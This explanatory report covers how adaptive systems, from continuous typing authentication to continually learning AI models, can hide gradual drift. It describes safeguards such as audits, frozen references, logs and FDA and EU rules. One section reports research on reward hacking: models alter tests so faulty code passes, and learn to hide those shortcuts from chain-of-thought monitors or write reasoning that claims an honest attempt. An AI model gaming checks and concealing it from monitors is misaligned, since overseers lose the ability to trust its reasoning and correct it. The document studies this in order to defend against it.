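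An agent that keeps training its weights on its own work is harder to check, because the operator can no longer trace every change in its behaviour to its notes. It resembles the models that adapt at test time, but its actions also influence which tasks and feedback it gets next. The operator can still save copies of the weights and rerun old tasks on each copy. Without those copies, the operator can compare the agent only with its recent behaviour, which changes as the agent does.

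### Retraining a monitoring classifier

Some operators of language models use a second model, a monitoring classifier, to flag dangerous requests or bad behaviour by the first model. This classifier may need retraining even if behaviour has not become worse. Some classifiers use the monitored model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Replacing the monitored model can make such a classifier useless at once, because the same position in the new network may represent something else. A classifier that uses only the text can keep running, but its old error rates may not apply to a model that writes differently.

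Longer inputs make monitoring harder even when the model is the same. Suppose a classifier scores a document passage by passage, raises an alarm if any passage scores above a threshold, and wrongly flags one harmless passage in 1,000. A harmless document with five passages has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, while a harmless document with 500 passages has a 39% chance if the errors are independent. Averaging the scores avoids these false alarms but can miss real danger. If one dangerous passage scores 0.9 and 499 harmless ones score 0.1, the average is 0.102, almost the same as for a harmless document.

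The operator therefore has to choose a new threshold. Keeping the number of alarms at its old level can hide an increase in misbehaviour. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the new one does so in 2%. A threshold that still flags 1% of tasks will miss at least half of the new model's misbehaviour. Training the classifier to treat the new model's ordinary output as normal has the same effect, because that output includes the extra misbehaviour. To avoid this, people have to label examples from the new model before the classifier learns from them.

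### When training acts on the monitored signal

In the masking described so far, the reference or the threshold moved towards the changed behaviour. Masking can also happen with a completely fixed monitor if training changes the signal the monitor uses.

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. A model can then learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes manual monitoring as the only general remedy so far, but one that is unlikely to scale. It presents monitoring the model's written reasoning as a promising alternative, since a model sometimes states openly there that it is taking a shortcut.

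Cheng quotes a test of this signal from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning itself, Google analysed an existing training run in which this had happened. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

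For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the model loses 0.5 points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.5 points if the model mentions it, which is less than an honest attempt, but the full point if it does not. Because training favours whatever scores highest, the model can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them, even if it has no intention to deceive.

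Google's percentages also show how misleading the monitored signal had become. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 solutions at first, and that the number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The table gives the resulting counts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
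| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. Someone who counted suspicious terms would have seen a fall of 61% and concluded that the problem was disappearing. This is concept shift for the monitor, because when the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the model is now about four times as likely to have taken one.

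There is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google could see the rise in shortcuts because it also examined the solutions.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the scoring may not be enough to keep it accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models with a common penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would rarely have written about shortcuts, so the penalty unintentionally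 discouraged mentioning them.

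## Checks that stay outside the adaptation

Training had distorted the model's reasoning, but Google's researchers also looked at its solutions and so noticed that shortcuts had become more common. Any safeguard against masking similarly needs evidence or a standard that the adaptation cannot alter. This takes more work than watching scores, because somebody has to enter passwords, label cases or keep old versions.

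### Passwords

Explicit re-authentication can catch an intruder however closely the template has come to match his typing, because he still needs the password. Kayacık and colleagues also use it to protect the profile. Their phone returns to training mode only after the user authenticates, and each authentication allows only a short period of training, such as a few hours. This is looser than supervised updating, because the phone treats hours of behaviour as the user's after a single password check.

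A few hours is a long time for a system that updates often. Suppose the owner enters her password at nine and a colleague takes over at ten. If the system updates every ten seconds, an exponential average with *a* = 0.1 would consist almost entirely of the colleague's data within ten minutes. Limiting the number of updates after each password entry would be safer than limiting the hours. After five updates, for example, the earlier data would still have 59% of the weight.

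A system that requests a password only after a low score gives a good imitator plenty of time to use the device. Kayacık and colleagues tested this by giving one owner's phone to different attackers. A stranger who took it to another city triggered the lock in about two minutes. The owner's housemate, who stayed at home and knew how the owner used the phone, had twelve minutes before it locked, and only 53% of his activity scored low enough to trigger a password request.

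Password requests at random times don't depend on the score. If a laptop asks for the password once an hour on average, an intruder who stays for 20 minutes has a 28% chance of being asked, however well he imitates the owner's typing. The owner gets about eight extra requests in an eight-hour day.

Anyone who knows the password passes every check, and a housemate may well know it. Mattukat and Lichter add that passwords are easy to steal, that people reuse them, and that password recovery gives attackers another way in. They advise against relying on a password alone where security matters.

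### Fresh labels

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an answer from someone who has not seen the model's. A radiologist could read a random sample of recent scans without knowing how the classifier labelled them, and the hospital could keep those scans out of the training data. Comparing the radiologist's readings with the classifier's labels would reveal confident mistakes and concept shift, which input-only monitors miss. But this takes expert time and won't reveal errors that both make.

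Waiting for outcomes costs less, but the model's own warnings can change them, as in the readmission example.

A fixed test set also takes less work, because the hospital labels it once and uses it for every new version. But passing it shows only how the model does on those particular cases, which proves less than passing a password check. As long as the password is secret, entering it correctly establishes who is at the keyboard, even after her typing has changed.

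Test sets also go out of date. Suppose a hospital collected its test cases in 2024 and a new treatment changed patients' outcomes in 2026. A model that has learned nothing about the treatment still scores as well as before, while one that has adapted correctly may score worse and so rank below the outdated model.

Test cases can also leak into training. A model that is right on 80% of new cases but has memorised 200 of the 1,000 test cases scores 84%. Choosing between versions can also inflate the score, even if no test case enters the training data. Suppose engineers try 20 equally good versions on the same 500 cases and keep the best. If the versions make independent mistakes, the winner scores about 3 points above its true accuracy on average. Real versions share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Replacing a leaked test set takes much longer than changing a leaked password,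 because the new cases need labels.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a model had an error rate of 5% at release, and the operator wants to know if it has risen to 10%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of randomly chosen cases to label is approximately

*n* = ((1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

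Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ is the new one. The normal distribution gives the constants 1.645 for the false alarm limit and 0.842 for the power. With these error rates, *n* is ((0.359 + 0.253)/0.05)², or about 150.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of labels needed because errors come in whole numbers. An alarm at 12 errors out of 150 detects the rise 83% of the time but has a 7.4% false alarm rate. An alarm at 13 has a 3.9% false alarm rate but detects the rise only 75% of the time. Meeting both limits takes a few more labels.

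| Rise in the error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 540 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 |

To detect a doubling in the rate of a rare failure, the operator needs about 8/*p*₀ labels, where *p*₀ is the old rate. The audit then contains about eight failures at the old rate and sixteen at the new one, which is just enough to tell the two rates apart.

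In authentication, each random password request supplies one label. Suppose strangers produce 0.1% of the typing that a system accepts, and that share doubles. Detecting the increase takes about 8,000 requests, or 22 years at one a day on a single laptop. A company with 1,000 laptops could detect it in eight days. On one laptop, random requests may catch an intruder, but they can't measure how often the system accepts one.

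An audit that finds no failures also only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If 150 cases contain no failures, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that an agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tasks without one. Reviewers can look for such mistakes where they seem most likely, but a sample chosen that way doesn't directly show how common they are.

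These figures are for a single audit. An operator who repeats the audit every month needs bounds that account for repeated checks, like those of the risk monitor.

### A frozen reference beside the moving one

In the steady-drift example, where hold time rises by 1 ms per session, the moving reference never triggers the alarm, but a reference frozen at 100 ms triggers it in session 16. Using both references also gives a hint about the kind of change:

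| Distance from moving reference | Distance from frozen reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Slow drift, or an older change that the template has absorbed |
| Large | Large | A sudden new change |
| Large | Small | A return to earlier behaviour |

The last row would apply if an injury had slowed the typist to 120 ms for several weeks and she then recovered.

The second reference takes up almost no storage, but it causes more password requests. If the typist's drift continues, a reference fixed at 100 ms raises an alarm in every session from the 16th on, or 35 times in 50 sessions. The system can avoid most of these alarms by replacing the reference after each correct password. It then requests a password only three times, in sessions 16, 32 and 48. The new reference should come from typing that follows the password, because someone else may have done the typing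 before it. Neither reference catches an intruder whose hold time is within 15 ms of the owner's.

The operator of an adapting model can keep running the released version on the same inputs. In the forecasting experiment, this often revealed a lasting change that did not show in the adapted model's errors. Running a second model can double the computation, but it reduces the number of labels needed to compare the two models' error rates. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference.

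Suppose the released and adapted models disagree on 60 of 1,000 patients, and each prediction is either "will return" or "will not". To compare the models' error rates, the hospital needs the true outcomes for only those 60. If the adapted model is right for 45 of them and the released model for the other 15, the adapted model's error rate is 3 percentage points lower. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, so the hospital still needs a random audit.

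### A cap on total movement

The network maps in the frog-boiling research had no limit on total change. A cap adds this limit by keeping the template within a set distance of its last verified value.

With a cap of 10 ms, the reference in the steady-drift example reaches 110 ms in session 18 and stops. The system can then require a password. If the password is correct, the system can start a new cap from fresh typing. If the system doesn't require a password, the typist's hold time keeps moving away from the reference, and the ordinary alarm sounds in session 26.

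This check is slower than comparing each session with the frozen reference, but a single odd session is less likely to trigger it because the template averages many sessions. The cap also limits the damage from poisoning when no alarm is triggered. It works whichever way the attacker pushes the template, whereas the direction check depends on the template moving in a consistent direction. The cap doesn't stop an attacker who needs to move the template by less than 10 ms.

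For an AI model, the operator can cap how much measured behaviour changes after the last full review. Suppose the cap lets the share of conversations in which the model flatters users rise by 5 percentage points. If each update adds 3 points, as in the earlier example, the second update exceeds the cap. Capping behaviour is better than capping how far the weights move, because a small change to important weights can alter many answers, but it works only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

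### Stored versions and a log

Detecting a bad update doesn't undo it. Suppose somebody fails a password check 20 sessions after the last successful one. With *a* = 0.1, the data from before those sessions has only 12% of the weight in the template. If the system saved a copy of the template at the last successful check, it can restore that copy without working out which of the 20 sessions were the owner's. But restoring it also discards anything the system correctly learned about her in that time. Old templates are also sensitive data, and Mattukat and Lichter advise encrypting stored biometric references.

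A company can restore an earlier model in the same way, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But restoring the weights does not repair the training data. If false warnings have changed the outcomes in a hospital's records, the next model trained on those records will learn the same errors. The hospital needs dated copies of the data as well, and the operator of an agent needs copies of the agent's prompts and memory.

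To choose which copy to restore, the operator needs a log of every adaptation. A useful entry would give the time, the versions before and after, the samples used and the source of their labels. The log might show that the template had moved 12 ms in 50 small updates since the user last entered a password. Such drift will go unnoticed unless a person or program reads the log, and the log can't be trusted if the adapting system can edit it. In authentication, a detailed log is also a privacy risk because it records when and how somebody works.

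### Change plans for medical devices in the US

Regulators have a similar problem with products that keep changing. Reviewing every update would be slow, but small changes could add up without any review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers a compromise in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for devices that use AI.

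The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, their likely effects, and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it described without a new submission for each. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents are not legally enforceable.

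Whether a plan exposes masking depends on what it compares each new version against. Suppose a model starts with 90% accuracy and the plan allows monthly retraining, provided each version is at most 1 percentage point worse than the last. After twelve permitted updates, accuracy could have fallen to 78%. If the plan instead required at least 87% accuracy on newly labelled cases, the fourth update to lose a full point would fail.

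### The EU AI Act

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to have them reassessed after a "substantial modification", or to do it themselves where the Act allows. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes in its notes to *Article 12*, covers changes after release that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose.

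For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the first assessment must have covered them. The documentation rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the provider to explain how it will keep the system compliant. If an assessor accepted a plan that let accuracy fall by a point a month, the plan would have the same flaw under the Act as in the US.

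Several other provisions resemble the safeguards described above:

- *Article 15* requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system continues to learn, they must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. It calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and mentions backup plans as an option.
- *Article 12* requires automatic logs that help to identify substantial modifications.
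- *Annex IV* requires documentation of how each version relates to earlier ones.
- *Article 72* requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that it still complies. *Recital 155* calls this key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15 and expect it to be hard to put into practice.

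*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in Articles 12 and 15 of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices. It left the exemption for planned changes as it was.

Article 72's status is less clear, because the amendment did not postpone it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the article's duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check don't apply yet, so the duties may have little practical effect until then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

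Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether learning counts as a change of design. A model that had changed greatly through its own updates might therefore remain exempt.

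Most continuous authentication probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

### Which rules would expose masking

| Rule | Would it expose masking? |
|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Yes, if the plan tests every version against a fixed limit with outside labels |
| Article 43, reassessment | Only if someone notices that the system has gone beyond the planned changes |
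| Article 12, logs | Not alone, but they help to trace a change that someone already suspects |
| Article 15, feedback loops | It requires providers to prevent or reduce them, which may not reveal one they missed |
| Article 72, monitoring | Yes, if the provider compares current accuracy with the originally declared figure, using outside labels |

Articles 15 and 72 together come closest to a frozen reference. A provider that declared 90% accuracy at release and later measured 84% would have clear evidence of a decline, however gradual. But Article 72 largely lets the provider choose the data, which can come from the system's operators or other sources. If the data include outcomes that the model has influenced, measured accuracy could stay at 90% while real accuracy fell.
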